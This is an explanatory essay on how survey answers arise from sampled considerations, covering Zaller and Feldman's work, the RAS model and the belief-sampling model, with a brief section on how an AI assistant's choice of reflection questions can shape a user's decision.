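# Attitudes as sampled considerations, and how questions set what is salient

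## Why people answer the same question differently on different days

In survey research, an attitude is a person's leaning for or against something, such as a policy, a politician or a change in their own life. Pollsters have usually assumed that people already have these leanings and report them when asked. Political scientists and psychologists developed a rival account, largely in the 1980s, in which most people have no finished opinion on most questions and put an answer together from a few relevant thoughts they recall. If this is right, anything that affects what a person recalls (the morning's news, the previous question, the wording of this one) can affect the answer.

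The standard example, from Zaller and Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), is a schoolteacher interviewed in a 1987 American telephone survey. In May, the teacher firmly supported more government services and spending, saying that the country faced a crisis in education and that any cut in federal spending would reduce school funds that were already too small. When an interviewer asked the same question a month later, the teacher wanted cuts, saying that government was too big, and did not mention the crisis in education.

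The teacher gave a sensible reason in each interview and showed no sign of being torn, so carelessness seems unlikely. The reversal need not mean a change of mind either, since a person can believe both that schools are short of money and that government is bloated, and a question about "government services" touches both beliefs. Zaller and Feldman proposed in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (1987), an earlier paper on the same interviews, that people like the teacher are in effect answering two different questions, because the same words bring schools to mind on one occasion and bureaucracy on another. They later added that thinking of one probably kept the teacher from thinking of the other. That is a guess about one person, and a real change of mind over four weeks could have produced the same answers.

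Most people in the 1987 survey stayed on the same side from May to June. The gap was short, and the interviewers had made them talk through their reasons, which may have made their answers more stable. More typical figures come from the National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of American voters, which in 1980 asked about 830 people the same questions twice, roughly six months apart. One question was whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia, and another was whether the government should provide fewer services to save money. Zaller and Feldman grouped the answers into two sides, a middle position and "unsure", and found that only 45 to 55 percent of people gave the same answer both times. About 30 percent would have matched by chance, because some answers are more popular than others.

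The grouping also understates how much answers changed, because the original scale had seven points and someone who moved from point 1 to point 3 still counts as giving the same answer. On Russia, 8 percent of people switched from wanting a tougher line to wanting cooperation, and 5 percent switched the other way. Everyone else whose answer changed moved into or out of the middle or "unsure" group.

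Separating random movement in people's answers from real changes of mind takes at least three interviews, because real change makes answers agree less the further apart they are. Stanley Feldman analyzed surveys with three and five rounds and attributed almost all the instability to random movement. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) still found about 23 percent of people switching answers on identical two-choice questions, so the instability is not specific to 1980.

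### Vague minds or vague questions

The American political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that answers change because large parts of the public have no real opinion, even on issues that politicians have fought over for years. In his view, such people don't want to disappoint the interviewer, so they pick an option more or less at random. In the starkest version of this view, people with real opinions give the same answer every time and everyone else answers purely at random.

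Converse meant that version for very abstract issues, and he later accepted that opinions could be more or less "crystallised". Zaller and Feldman complain that nobody has defined a crystallised opinion. If we can recognise one only by seeing that a person's answers stay the same, then crystallisation does not explain why they stay the same.

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) argued that people have steady opinions but answer inconsistently because survey questions and their answer options are vague. Turning an opinion into a point on a scale therefore involves some guesswork, and the guess comes out differently each time, much as a bathroom scale can give slightly different readings of a steady weight. Achen estimated the size of this "measurement error", applied the estimate to Converse's own data, and found that it accounted for nearly all the inconsistency.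 He also found that different sorts of people differed very little in how well they seemed to understand the questions, which is evidence against blaming the inconsistency on an ignorant section of the public. And he pointed out that Converse had needed to revise his questions before putting them to members of Congress, because the simple wording made them hard to answer.

The problem with this account is that it explains little about what "error" consists of, even though Zaller and Feldman estimate that error makes up half or more of the variation in answers to a typical attitude question.

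Neither explanation fits the teacher well. A person with no opinion does not usually volunteer an argument about school funding. Achen's explanation is more plausible, since "government services" is a very vague phrase, but vagueness alone does not explain why the teacher had an emphatic argument ready for each side.

### People who hold both sides

The third explanation starts from the idea that people hold conflicting opinions, and it draws heavily on a set of long interviews. In *What's Fair?* (1981), Hochschild wanted to know why poorer Americans do not press harder for a redistribution of wealth, which she had not been able to learn from polls. She drew names at random from a rich and a poor neighbourhood in the New Haven area of Connecticut and interviewed 28 people, sixteen with incomes between $2,000 and $12,000 and twelve with incomes above $35,000. Each talked to her in three sessions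 of about two hours. They readily answered fixed-choice questions, but given room to talk, people "shade, modulate, deny, retract, or just grind to a halt in frustration".

Vincent Sartori, one of the poorer men, could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought the rich mostly did not deserve their money and the poor were not usually to blame for their condition. But he was also angry at "welfare cheats" and wanted social workers to check on claimants often. Barbara Azlinsky also went back and forth on welfare, and in her case Hochschild could see that her view depended on whether she was thinking of people as citizens in need or as unproductive workers.

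Michael McFarland's view of communism shifted as he talked. He first described it as a system in which the state runs your life and you lack freedoms. When he got to housing, food and never having to worry about the next bill, he warmed to it. When he talked about his job and his taxes again, he went back to complaining about lazy workers.

All of these people had opinions, and they had hours to clear up anything vague in the questions. Their answers changed because they had different beliefs of their own in mind at different moments.

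Zaller and Feldman give three reasons for caution about Hochschild's 28 conversations: the group was not representative, she gave more attention to its articulate members, and by pressing people to think critically she may have created ambivalence where there had been none. Hochschild herself did not claim that her sample represented the country. The concern about pressing people is harder to set aside, but the telephone interviewers of 1987 pressed far more lightly. They asked only what came to mind about the main phrases in each question, and about two-thirds of the people they asked in this way still gave reasons on both sides of an issue over the two interviews. Hochschild's questioning therefore probably did not create all of the conflict. Zaller and Feldman took that conflict as the starting point for a simple, informal model of how people answer surveys.

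People in Hochschild's study often knew they were torn, and it upset them, but the teacher in the other study showed no sign of knowing.

### A job offer

Suppose a nurse is offered a job at a hospital in another city. The job pays better, has fewer night shifts, and would get her away from a rude ward manager, but her mother and friends live near her present home. Each of these is a *consideration*, meaning any thought, belief, feeling or memory that gives her a reason to favour one side. A vague dread of packing and a calculation about rent both count. Her *pool* is all the considerations about the move in her memory, whether or not she is thinking of them now. Say there are twelve, eight for going and four against.

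She rarely thinks of all twelve at once. On Monday, after a run of night shifts, a friend asks whether she will go. The pay, the nights and the ward manager come to mind, and she says yes, of course. On Sunday, after lunch at her mother's, another friend asks. This time she thinks of her mother, her friends and the pay, and says probably not. The few considerations that come to mind when she forms an answer are her *sample*. Her pool has barely changed between Monday and Sunday, but the *salience* of the considerations in it has. Salience is how easily a consideration comes to mind at a given moment (psychologists also call it accessibility).

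The nurse is ambivalent on both days, even though she feels no doubt on Monday. *Ambivalence* here means holding considerations on both sides of an issue, knowingly or not.

Researchers cannot inspect a pool of considerations directly, but they can measure how stable people's answers are. They might ask a few hundred nurses with similar offers to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they want to go, and then ask them again a month later. The *test-retest correlation* measures how closely the second set of answers matches the first. It is 1 if the two sets line up perfectly and close to 0 if a nurse's first rating does not help predict her second. Converse's coin-tossing, Achen's vague questions and a shifting sample of considerations would all lower the correlation, so researchers cannot tell the cause from a low figure alone.

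### An assistant that asks the questions

The nurse might also take her decision to an AI assistant. In *Reflection Before Action*, Tarvirdians and Chandrasegaran (2025) say that people increasingly do this with major life choices, but object that the assistants often steer users towards a solution. They want more attention to the thinking that comes before a choice, and they assess that thinking by its breadth (how many kinds of thought it includes) and its depth (how far the person develops each one).

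OpenAI has said that when a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should not give an answer but should help the person think it through, partly by asking questions. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, a draft passage for the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave, also favours questions, though it would have the assistant make a recommendation if the user wants one and has supplied enough context. It also says assistants should point out alternatives that users have not considered. Doing so could give users new considerations, whereas a plain question mostly brings to mind ones they already have.

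A *reflection question* is one that an assistant asks to help a user work out what they think or want, rather than to obtain a fact, as "When does the hospital need your answer?" would. Suppose the assistant asks the nurse, "What would your evenings be like in the new city?" She pictures an empty flat and thinks of the friends she would be leaving, and the move looks worse. If the assistant had asked what she would do with the extra money, she might have thought of a debt she could clear. Neither question contains an opinion about the job.

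Careful instructions may not avoid this problem. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes a conversational agent for people facing a big decision. The instructions for its baseline version tell it to ask one short, neutral, non-leading question at a time and introduce no new viewpoints, but also to help users explore aspects they may have overlooked. If the nurse has overlooked several, the agent has to pick one to ask about, and it could reasonably choose either her evenings or her debt.

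An assistant that chooses which questions to ask the nurse might also determine her view, even if the wording is neutral. This could happen if a question's topic decides which considerations come to mind and those considerations decide her answer. The choice of questions might matter less if she already has a settled preference and simply reports it, or if she notices what a question left out and allows for it.

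Asking more questions doesn't always make the sample of considerations more representative. A *representative sample* is one whose balance matches that of a stated pool. A representative sample of the nurse's present memories would have two considerations in favour of the move for every one against. The pool has to be stated because what she remembers today differs from what she would know after a week in the new city. Ten questions should bring up more of her twelve considerations than one question does. But if all ten are about evenings and friends, she could recall every reason against the move and hardly any of the eight in favour, so the larger sample would be less representative. The teacher brought up both the schools and the bloated government, but one at a time, and a researcher had to put them side by side using notes from both interviews.

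## The Receive-Accept-Sample model

By May 1987 the schoolteacher probably already had both thoughts in memory, one about underfunded schools and one about bloated government. The model in Zaller and Feldman's article starts with such thoughts and doesn't explain how they got there. *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (Zaller, 1992) also explains how people pick up political information from politicians, experts and the news media and turn it into preferences. Political scientists call the book's model Receive-Accept-Sample, or RAS.

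Few parts of the model were new. Twenty years later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) described the book as mainly an organizational achievement, because its key ideas came from studies that were at least a decade old, in fields that had little contact with each other.

### From message to answer

Suppose a politician argues on the evening news that the government should cut services because its debts will fall on today's children. A woman watching at home *receives* this message if she hears and understands it. She accepts or resists it depending on her *predispositions*, which are existing leanings such as her values and her party. If she accepts it, she adds it to her pool of considerations as a reason to favour cuts. When an interviewer asks her about government services months later, she answers from the considerations that are salient at that moment, which may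 not include the debt.

Zaller built this account on four axioms, which lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare and a course handout, Masaryk University's *Zaller's RAS Model*, quote between them. In plainer words they are:

- **Reception.** The more a person engages with an issue, the more likely they are to come across messages about it and understand them.
- **Resistance.** People tend to resist arguments that conflict with their predispositions, but only if they know enough to see the conflict.
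- **Accessibility.** The more recently a person has thought about a consideration, the faster they can recall it and others related to it.
- **Response.** People answer a survey question by averaging over the considerations that are salient to them at the time.

The resistance axiom is the least obvious of these. A keen free-trader is predisposed to object to a speech in favour of "anti-dumping duties", but she might agree with it if she doesn't know that these are a kind of tariff. Because people need such knowledge to connect a message to their predispositions, Zaller expects well-informed people to be the most selective about what they accept, and the most partisan.

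Opinions about the American budget deficit fit this expectation. In December 2007, when a Republican president was running a deficit, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call it a very important problem. By December 2011, a Democratic president was running a deficit, and Republicans were more worried than Democrats. In both years the gap between the parties was widest among the best-informed people. Independent reasoning about deficits does not easily explain that reversal. But Zaller concedes that these surveys contain no direct evidence about messages, so they don't show that messages caused the pattern.

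The 1992 article by Zaller and Feldman has only three axioms: ambivalence, response and accessibility. The response axiom is almost the same as in the book. Averaging need not take much effort, because if only one consideration comes to mind, the average is just that consideration. Zaller and Feldman think this may often happen when an interviewer asks for a string of quick answers on subjects people rarely think about. Their accessibility axiom is about the likelihood of recall instead of its speed. Recall is partly a matter of chance, and recent thoughts are somewhat more likely to come to mind.

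The larger difference is that the article assumes most people have opposing considerations on most issues, while the book derives this ambivalence from reception and resistance. Someone who hears arguments from both sides, but doesn't know enough to reject the ones that conflict with her leanings, will accept some from each side. A well-informed person hears more arguments but screens them better, so her pool of considerations is larger and more one-sided.

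### Why moderately informed people can change most

Awareness, meaning how closely a person follows politics and how much they know about it, therefore has two opposite effects on persuasion. It makes people more likely to receive a message, and more likely to resist it if it goes against their leanings. A person changes only by both receiving a message and accepting it, so the chance of change is one probability multiplied by the other:

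chance of change = chance of receiving × chance of accepting what is received

Each of these chances is a function of awareness. Since a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, an S-shaped (logistic) curve is a convenient way to write both. For a message that runs against a person's leanings:

receiving = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₀ + a₁A)))

accepting = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ − b₁A − b₂P)))

Here A is the person's awareness and P is how strongly their predispositions oppose the message. The numbers a₁, b₁ and b₂ are positive, so a person with more awareness is more likely to receive the message but less likely to accept it, and stronger opposition also makes acceptance less likely. a₀ is higher when the message gets more coverage, and b₀ is higher when it is more persuasive to everybody.

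Some invented figures show what happens when the two curves are multiplied.

| Awareness | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting | Chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

People with little awareness would accept the message readily, but most of them never hear it. Nearly all highly aware people hear it, but they mostly reject it. People in the middle hear it fairly often and accept it fairly often, so their attitudes change about twice as much as those of either other group.

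This result depends on the figures. If the message is loud enough to raise the chances of receiving it to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.98, the chances of change become 0.56, 0.54 and about 0.20, so the least aware change slightly more than the moderately aware. If the message is as quiet as in the table but nobody has a partisan reason to resist it, and everyone who hears it accepts it with probability 0.8, the chances of change are 0.16, 0.48 and 0.72, so the most aware change most. Wikisum's *Zaller*, a set of anonymous student notes on the book, gives a political example of each pattern: the least aware are easiest to move in presidential elections, where messages are very intense; the moderately aware in contested House elections; and the most aware early in a primary campaign, when there is little partisan basis for resistance.

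Real debates usually have two sides, and Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, had already extended the idea of reception and acceptance to citizens who hear opposing messages. The book applied the full two-message version to one case, the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed American liberals became more supportive of the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. On Zaller's account, the pro-war message was stronger and reached moderately informed people, while an antiwar message was only beginning to emerge, and the liberals who picked it up were those who followed politics closely.

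Over the same two years, moderately informed liberals moved the opposite way on the war from better-informed liberals. Zaller regards this crossing pattern as the clearest evidence that opinion depends on the flow of messages, and says that he has found it again in the 1984 Democratic primaries and in congressional elections. The idea that well-informed people had simply thought harder about the war does not easily explain the pattern, though it would explain a steady drift of informed liberals to one side and informed conservatives to the other. The model's prediction is simpler when two campaigns are about equally visible. According to *The RAS Model*, a 2005 test of the theory, the public should then split along party lines, and the most aware people should split furthest.

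### The balance of the pool

Once considerations are in the pool, the model needs a rule for getting from them to an answer. Wikisum gives it as:

Prob(liberal answer) = L / (L + C)

L is the number of liberal considerations available in the person's mind and C is the number of conservative ones. The same rule applies to a private decision. The nurse has eight considerations for moving and four against, so the chance that she says yes when a friend asks is 8 / (8 + 4), or about 67 percent.

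This is exactly the chance of a yes if she draws one consideration at random and answers from it. If she averages over several, the larger side will win more often than this. The rule also treats every consideration as equally weighty and equally easy to recall, so a debt that keeps her awake counts for no more than a vague dread of packing. The rule is best read as a rough average over many occasions, since on any one day recent considerations are more likely to come to mind.

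In a similar example from Zaller and Feldman, one person's considerations on an issue are 80 percent liberal and another's are 80 percent conservative, and each answers from a single consideration. Both will sometimes contradict themselves, but over many interviews the first will give liberal answers 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent. Each person's answers fluctuate a lot around a stable tendency.

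Achen's theory of steady opinions and vague questions also predicts this pattern. In their 1987 report, Zaller and Feldman accept that the average of a person's considerations would be statistically indistinguishable from the "true attitude" that models like Achen's estimate. The theories differ in how they explain the fluctuation.

The formula also separates two ways of changing someone's answer. A colleague who persuades the nurse of two new drawbacks to the job changes her pool of considerations, and her chance of saying yes falls to 8 / (8 + 6), about 57 percent. She might well say yes again that evening, even though she is now less likely to. In the RAS model, persuasion mostly works by gradually changing the pool. A reflection question, such as the one about her evenings, mostly changes which considerations she samples, and its effect could be immediate and could fade.

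### What the 1987 interviewers asked

Researchers could test the rule directly if they could count L and C. The National Election Studies' 1987 pilot study came about as close to counting them as a telephone survey can, because its interviewers asked people for their thoughts as well as their answers.

The researchers interviewed 457 people in May and 360 in June, all of whom had taken part in the previous year's national survey. They included extra people who had scored low on political information, because surveys that interview people repeatedly tend to end up with too few of the less informed. This reduced the shortage but did not quite remove it.

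Interviewers asked three policy questions: whether the government should guarantee everyone a job and a good standard of living or let people get ahead on their own, whether it should provide more services or fewer, and whether it should make special efforts to improve the position of Black Americans. The questions originally used seven-point scales, but over the telephone people chose a side.

A random half of the sample answered each question in the ordinary way, and the interviewer then asked them "exactly what things went through your mind". Zaller and Feldman call this open question a *retrospective* probe. The other half got a *stop-and-think* probe, in which they heard the policy question but had to talk about its main phrases before answering. On jobs, for instance, the interviewer asked what came to mind about the government making sure that everyone has a good standard of living,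 and then about letting each person get ahead on their own. The interviewer then reread the question and took an answer. Each person got the same kind of probe in both months.

The retrospective probe is meant to capture the sample. The stop-and-think probe makes people search their memories more widely than usual, so it should bring up more of the pool, though certainly not all of it.

Interviewers wrote down what people said, and coders at the University of Michigan recorded which side each remark favoured and which of more than 140 subjects it concerned. People averaged 2.9 usable remarks per question after the retrospective probe and 3.7 after the stop-and-think probe. Three quarters of all remarks clearly favoured one side. Politically aware people made more remarks, as one would expect from the reception axiom. On government services, the least aware averaged 2.3 remarks and the most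 aware 4.7.

### Ambivalence, and the link from thoughts to answers

Zaller and Feldman counted a person as ambivalent on an issue if, in either interview or across the two, the person gave reasons on opposing sides, said the choice was hard ("That's a tough question"), or made a single remark that recognised both sides. By this measure, 36 to 48 percent of the retrospective group were ambivalent, depending on the issue, compared with about 75 percent of the stop-and-think group on every issue.

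The measure is generous, since people may say "that's a tough question" only to play for time. But if we count only people who gave at least one reason on each side, the figures are still 26 to 42 percent for the retrospective group and 63 to 71 percent for the stop-and-think group. So most people could give reasons for both sides when an interviewer prompted them to. I find this persuasive evidence that they had such reasons available, but weaker evidence of how much the reasons mattered to them. In 1987 Zaller and Feldman admitted that they could not tell people who were deeply torn from people who "glibly mention several different ideas" because someone had invited them to talk.

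The response axiom also requires people's answers to follow the balance of the thoughts they have at the time. In the pilot study, the two were clearly connected. Within a single interview, the correlation between the balance of a person's remarks and their answer averaged about 0.70 for the retrospective group and about 0.40 for the stop-and-think group. (At 1, the remarks would predict the answer perfectly.) When Zaller and Feldman combined both interviews, the averages rose to about 0.80 and 0.50. By contrast, some psychologists had earlier found little or no connection between what people recalled and what they judged, and argued that people retrieve an evaluation they formed earlier.

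The retrospective figure is higher but harder to interpret. People in that group listed their thoughts after answering, and someone who has just told a stranger that the government should cut services has a motive to list reasons for cutting them. Zaller and Feldman raise this possibility in the 1987 report, although in the later article they attribute much of the gap between the groups to recording errors, which seem to have been more common with the stop-and-think version. People in the stop-and-think group gave their thoughts first and had no recorded answer to defend, so I put more weight on their correlation of 0.40, which is moderate. But someone in that group who already had a settled opinion could have let it influence what they said about each phrase. Zaller and Feldman state in the article that these correlations do not prove that the thoughts caused the answers.

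The 1987 report also raised some doubt about the averaging. It leaned towards a different rule, in which one dominant consideration decides the answer and the others count for little. If people average, a full list of someone's remarks in May should help to predict their answer in June, because it shows whether the May decision was lopsided or close, which a bare yes or no does not. But in the retrospective group, the bare May answer was the better predictor on all three issues, and the remarks added very little on most tests. With the stop-and-think probe, the remarks did help, perhaps because talking first led people to take more into account.

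Zaller and Feldman called this evidence inconclusive, and their later axiom allows people to answer from one consideration or from many. If the nurse averages over six considerations, a question that brings up one more should change her answer only modestly, but if she goes with whatever dominates her thinking, a single question about her evenings could determine her answer that day.

### Why conflict within one interview predicted so little

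The model also implies that people with evenly balanced considerations should give the least stable answers. To test this, Zaller and Feldman scored how consistently each person's remarks favoured one side across both interviews:

consistency = |liberal remarks − conservative remarks| / (liberal + conservative + ambivalent remarks)

The score is 1 if every remark favoured the same side and 0 if the two sides were equal. With only two possible answers, people at 0 should give the same answer twice about half the time, as they would by tossing a coin. People at 1 should always do so. These are the percentages who actually gave the same answer in May and June:

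| Kind of probe and consistency score | Job guarantees | Government services | Aid to Black Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective, score 0 | 50 | 59 | 57 |
| Retrospective, score 1 | 91 | 87 | 96 |
| Stop-and-think, score 0 | 63 | 54 | 57 |
| Stop-and-think, score 1 | 88 | 73 | 88 |

The differences run in the predicted direction in every column, and five of the six tests were statistically significant, all but the one for government services with the stop-and-think probe. But some of the groups are tiny. Only seven people in the retrospective group had evenly balanced remarks on job guarantees, so a single person would move that figure by 14 points.

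Surprisingly, when Zaller and Feldman calculated the same score from one interview alone, it barely predicted whether a person's answer would change. People who raised considerations on both sides in May were hardly more likely than others to switch in June.

In the sampling model, one reason is that what a person says in one interview is only a sample of the pool. The teacher talked only about schools in May and would have scored as perfectly consistent, because nothing in that interview brought up the other side of the teacher's thinking. Conversely, someone who mentions both sides in May might mention both again in June and reach the same answer. Answers are unstable because different considerations are salient on different days, and a researcher needs at least two interviews to see that.

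In the 1987 report, Zaller and Feldman suggested that this starts with how people interpret a question. Someone may take a question on guaranteed living standards to be about welfare cheats, which more or less fixes their answer, even if they go on to admit that some people need help. The retrospective group gave this idea some support. Among people who raised none of the same subjects in both interviews, between 73 and 89 percent gave the same answer twice, depending on the issue. Everyone who repeated three or more subjects did so, though there were only 11 to 13 such people per issue. Repeating subjects made little difference in the stop-and-think group.

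Justifying answers after giving them could explain part of the result. A respondent might say yes in May and no in June for no particular reason, and each time give reasons for the answer he had just given. His remarks would then agree within each interview and conflict across the two simply because he switched. The retrospective results cannot exclude this. The stop-and-think results are less open to this explanation because respondents made their remarks before answering. Consistency of remarks across the two interviews still predicted stable answers there, though less strongly.

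Individual cases were also messier than the teacher's. One man opposed job guarantees both times, although the considerations he mentioned changed. In May he also spoke of a duty to help the needy, and in June he gave six reasons on the conservative side and none on the other. A woman gave much the same conflicting reasons in both months but switched from the conservative answer to the liberal one. Zaller and Feldman suggest that she may in effect have tossed a mental coin between two views she really held.

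### Coding errors and other limits

Most of the figures above depend on coders' readings of hurried notes. When two coders read the same interview, they differed in 10 to 15 percent of cases, and about a tenth of all remarks were too unclear to assign to a side. Three remarks in a row could also be three considerations or one stated at length, and Zaller and Feldman could not always tell which, even in the interviews they listened to live.

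People with perfectly consistent remarks were not perfectly stable, which Zaller and Feldman blame on coding error. They point out that consistency predicted stability best on the items with the fewest uncodable remarks. That relationship was very strong, but it rests on six data points, so I would treat their explanation as a reasonable guess. Errors in recording the answers may also have contributed. In about 5 percent of cases, a person's remarks overwhelmingly favored one side but the recorded answer favored the other, which Zaller and Feldman took to be a mistake by the person or the interviewer.

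Because so few people changed sides between May and June, the case for the model depends partly on how many other patterns it can explain. Zaller and Feldman list 17 that it should account for, including the effects of question order. They also report one clear failure, which is that making people think more before they answered did not reliably make their answers steadier. They grant that most of the patterns, taken one at a time, could have other explanations, but argue that no rival model covers as many of them with so few assumptions.

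### Zaller's second thoughts

In his 2012 reassessment, Zaller kept the core of the RAS model but gave up much of what he had built around it. He withdrew the book's parable of Purple Land, an imaginary country where experts with a scientific outlook work out policies, which then spread through the parties to the public. He now thought that real policies more often start with interest groups and activists. For example, feminists and religious conservatives fought their way into the two American parties and made abortion a party issue, with very little input from science.

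Zaller also decided that the book had exaggerated how far leaders can shape opinion. In 1963 President Kennedy privately doubted that the United States could stay in Vietnam, but he believed that voters would throw him out of office if he let it fall to the communists. Polls at the time showed no such deep commitment. Zaller borrows the term "latent opinion" for such views, which surveys may miss and which appear only when events or an opponent's attacks bring them out. If politicians avoid arguing for things they expect the public to reject, then researchers mostly observe messages that had a good chance of working, and will overestimate the power of messages in general.

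Some opinions hardly fluctuate. Zaller cites work by Achen and Larry Bartels on a survey that asked people about abortion in 1982 and again in 1997. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 for party identification. Only nine of 935 people had no opinion in 1982. When the parties took opposite sides on abortion, some voters changed party and kept their view. The original theory allowed for people whose considerations all point one way. But Zaller came to think that such firm views, each held by a limited group who care about that issue, matter more in politics than the book had implied.

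At the other extreme, people state opinions that they do not seem to mean very much. When President Nixon announced wage and price controls in 1971, support for them among Republican activists rose from 37 to 82 percent, although the policy went against the party's principles. The book had presented this as a demonstration of leadership. In 2012 Zaller took it as a sign of how weakly people had held their original opinion. He was also troubled by Gabriel Lenz's finding that voters who adopt their party's position during a campaign do not then base their vote on it.

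Zaller conceded less on measurement error. Critics had argued that correcting for it makes poorly informed people's opinions look nearly as coherent as well-informed people's. Zaller objected that Paul Goren's correction removes all the random movement in people's answers, including any that comes from ambivalence, and so assumes away the point in dispute. When he applied an equal correction to everyone in two of Goren's tests, the link between general values and policy opinions was still about 60 percent stronger in the best-informed third of people than in the least-informed third. He accepted that information matters less for connecting closely related views, such as individualism and opposition to food stamps, than for connecting unrelated ones, such as abortion and global warming.

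Zaller conceded that the RAS model can reproduce so many patterns in a single survey that fitting one of them explains very little. For example, some well-informed Republicans opposed President Bush's plan to invade Iraq in 2002, which seems to conflict with a theory in which informed partisans follow their leaders. Yet Zaller showed that the model could reproduce this pattern "rather easily" once he allowed for other sources of resistance, such as age and attitudes to immigrants. Stricter tests need data in which the messages change over time or differ between groups, as they did over Vietnam.

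He also left open how firmly and for how long people hold on to the messages they accept. If accepted arguments stay in memory for years, then L and C change slowly and a person's long-run tendency is meaningful. If most of them fade within weeks, much of what looks like a shifting sample could be the pool itself changing as people forget old arguments and accept new ones.

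## The belief-sampling model and the arithmetic of small samples

Zaller wanted to know how people come by their considerations, while psychologists working on surveys in the same years were more interested in the few seconds between hearing a question and answering it. In *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) treated an attitude as a network of linked beliefs about a subject, held in long-term memory. Their "beliefs" included images, feelings and memories of particular experiences as well as general propositions, so the term is roughly equivalent to "considerations" here.

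On this view, a person's answers can vary even when the attitude is stable. The network may change slowly, but the person has to produce each answer afresh, and an unreliable process can give different answers from the same network.

### Four stages of an answer

Suppose an interviewer asks whether you favour the Monetary Control Bill. You have to decide what the question is about (interpretation), bring relevant beliefs and feelings to mind (retrieval), work out what they add up to (judgment), and fit the result to one of the answers offered (response).

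Tourangeau and Rasinski studied how people interpret survey questions by asking about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before Congress. When a block of questions about inflation came immediately before the question about the bill, 27.5 percent of people favoured it, compared with 12.5 percent after neutral questions. Apparently the inflation questions led people to take it for an anti-inflation measure. When the same inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire, support was 8.8 percent. When the researchers repeated the study with another unfamiliar issue, clearer wording removed the effect, which suggests that the earlier questions had changed what people took the later one to mean.

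Sampling happens during retrieval, and the sample over-represents the most accessible considerations. Tourangeau and Rasinski list six influences on accessibility, taken from earlier work by Higgins and King: a person's expectations, their current goals, how recently and how often they have used the idea, what stands out in the situation, and how the idea connects to others. Most of these have little to do with how much the idea matters to the person. Someone who cares little about the subject may retrieve almost nothing relevant and rely on a superficial cue, such as whether the person making an argument seems attractive or credible.

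Tourangeau and Rasinski borrowed their account of judgment from the psychologist Norman Anderson. A person places each belief on a scale, such as good to bad, weights it by its credibility and importance, and combines the beliefs by a rule such as averaging or adding. People often don't need to do this. Someone who recalls the belief that abortion is murder can immediately reject the statement "Abortion is not taking a life", and someone with a well-formed attitude may recall an overall judgment.

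At the response stage, people match their judgment to the options, and they may edit it to agree with what they said earlier or to look respectable. So the same judgment can lead to different recorded answers. Achen attributes unstable answers to vague questions and scales. In this scheme, vagueness causes trouble with interpretation and response, so his explanation is compatible with sampling, which happens between those stages.

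### An average of what comes to mind

In 2000, Tourangeau and Rasinski, with the psychologist Lance Rips, developed the retrieval and judgment stages into the *belief-sampling model*. In its simplest form, a person's judgment is the plain average of whatever they retrieved:

judgment = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here n is the number of considerations retrieved, and each s is how favourable one of them is, with negative numbers for reasons against. Suppose the nurse with the job offer rates the higher pay +3, the fewer night shifts +2 and escaping her manager +1. On Monday, when these three come to mind, her average is +2. On Sunday she thinks of her mother (−3), her friends (−2) and the pay (+3), and her average falls to about −0.7, although none of her ratings has changed.

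Zaller's formula, which gave the nurse a 67 percent chance of a yes, counts only how many considerations lie on each side. That is the belief-sampling model with n = 1. If she averages over three equally strong considerations drawn at random, the chance of a yes rises to 76 percent, and with five it is 85 percent. (Koriat and Adiv (2011) use a majority vote in place of an average in their own sampling model.)

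The two accounts differ slightly on what people have in store. Zaller's pool is often pictured as a bucket. People drop in the political arguments they accept and later pull out a few, mostly from near the top. The belief-sampling store is more mixed. *Citizen attitudes to non-treatment decision making*, a Norwegian survey on medical ethics that relies on the model, lists feelings, beliefs, vague impressions, general values and existing evaluations among the store's contents. The paper therefore treats its results as intuitions more than considered ethical judgments, because most respondents had presumably never thought about such cases.

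If the store contains existing evaluations, the nurse's sample can include a verdict she reached last month ("I'd be mad to leave") as well as the reasons that led to it. A store of separate arguments has no obvious place for such a verdict. But the belief-sampling model takes the store's contents as given, whereas most of Zaller's theory is about how people acquire them.

The psychologists Wilson and Hodges go further in a model that Zaller and Feldman cite, in which attitudes themselves are "temporary constructs" that people make up on the spot from a large and conflicted database. Much of the disagreement over whether attitudes are temporary is about whether "attitude" should refer to the database or to the answer.

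### How closely two answers should agree

If answers are averages of small samples, simple algebra gives the test-retest correlation that researchers should expect. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

In a hypothetical example, a few hundred nurses have similar job offers. Each nurse's true balance is the long-run average of her considerations. These balances have a variance of 1 across the nurses, so a typical nurse is about one point from the group average. Each nurse's considerations are more spread out, with a variance of 4 around her true balance. She recalls n of them at random and averages them.

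Averaging n independent items divides their variance by n, so the luck of the draw adds 4/n to the variance of the answers, and the total is 1 + 4/n. A month later she answers again. The two answers have her true balance in common, which contributes 1. They also share the luck of any consideration she recalls both times. If q is the share of her considerations that she repeats, this contributes another 4q/n. The correlation between the two sets of answers is what they have in common divided by the total:

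r = (1 + 4q/n) / (1 + 4/n)

Because the true balance is known in this example, we can also calculate its correlation with a single answer. The correlation is 1/√(1 + 4/n), which does not depend on q.

| Considerations recalled (n) | Share repeated (q) | Correlation between the two answers (r) | Correlation of one answer with the true balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
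| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

Nurses who recall eight fresh considerations each time are exactly as consistent as nurses who recall two and repeat one of them, but the first group's answers reflect their true balance much more accurately. The nurses in the last row are perfectly consistent, yet their answers are no more accurate than those in the first row. Consistent answers can therefore come from recalling the same few considerations each time.

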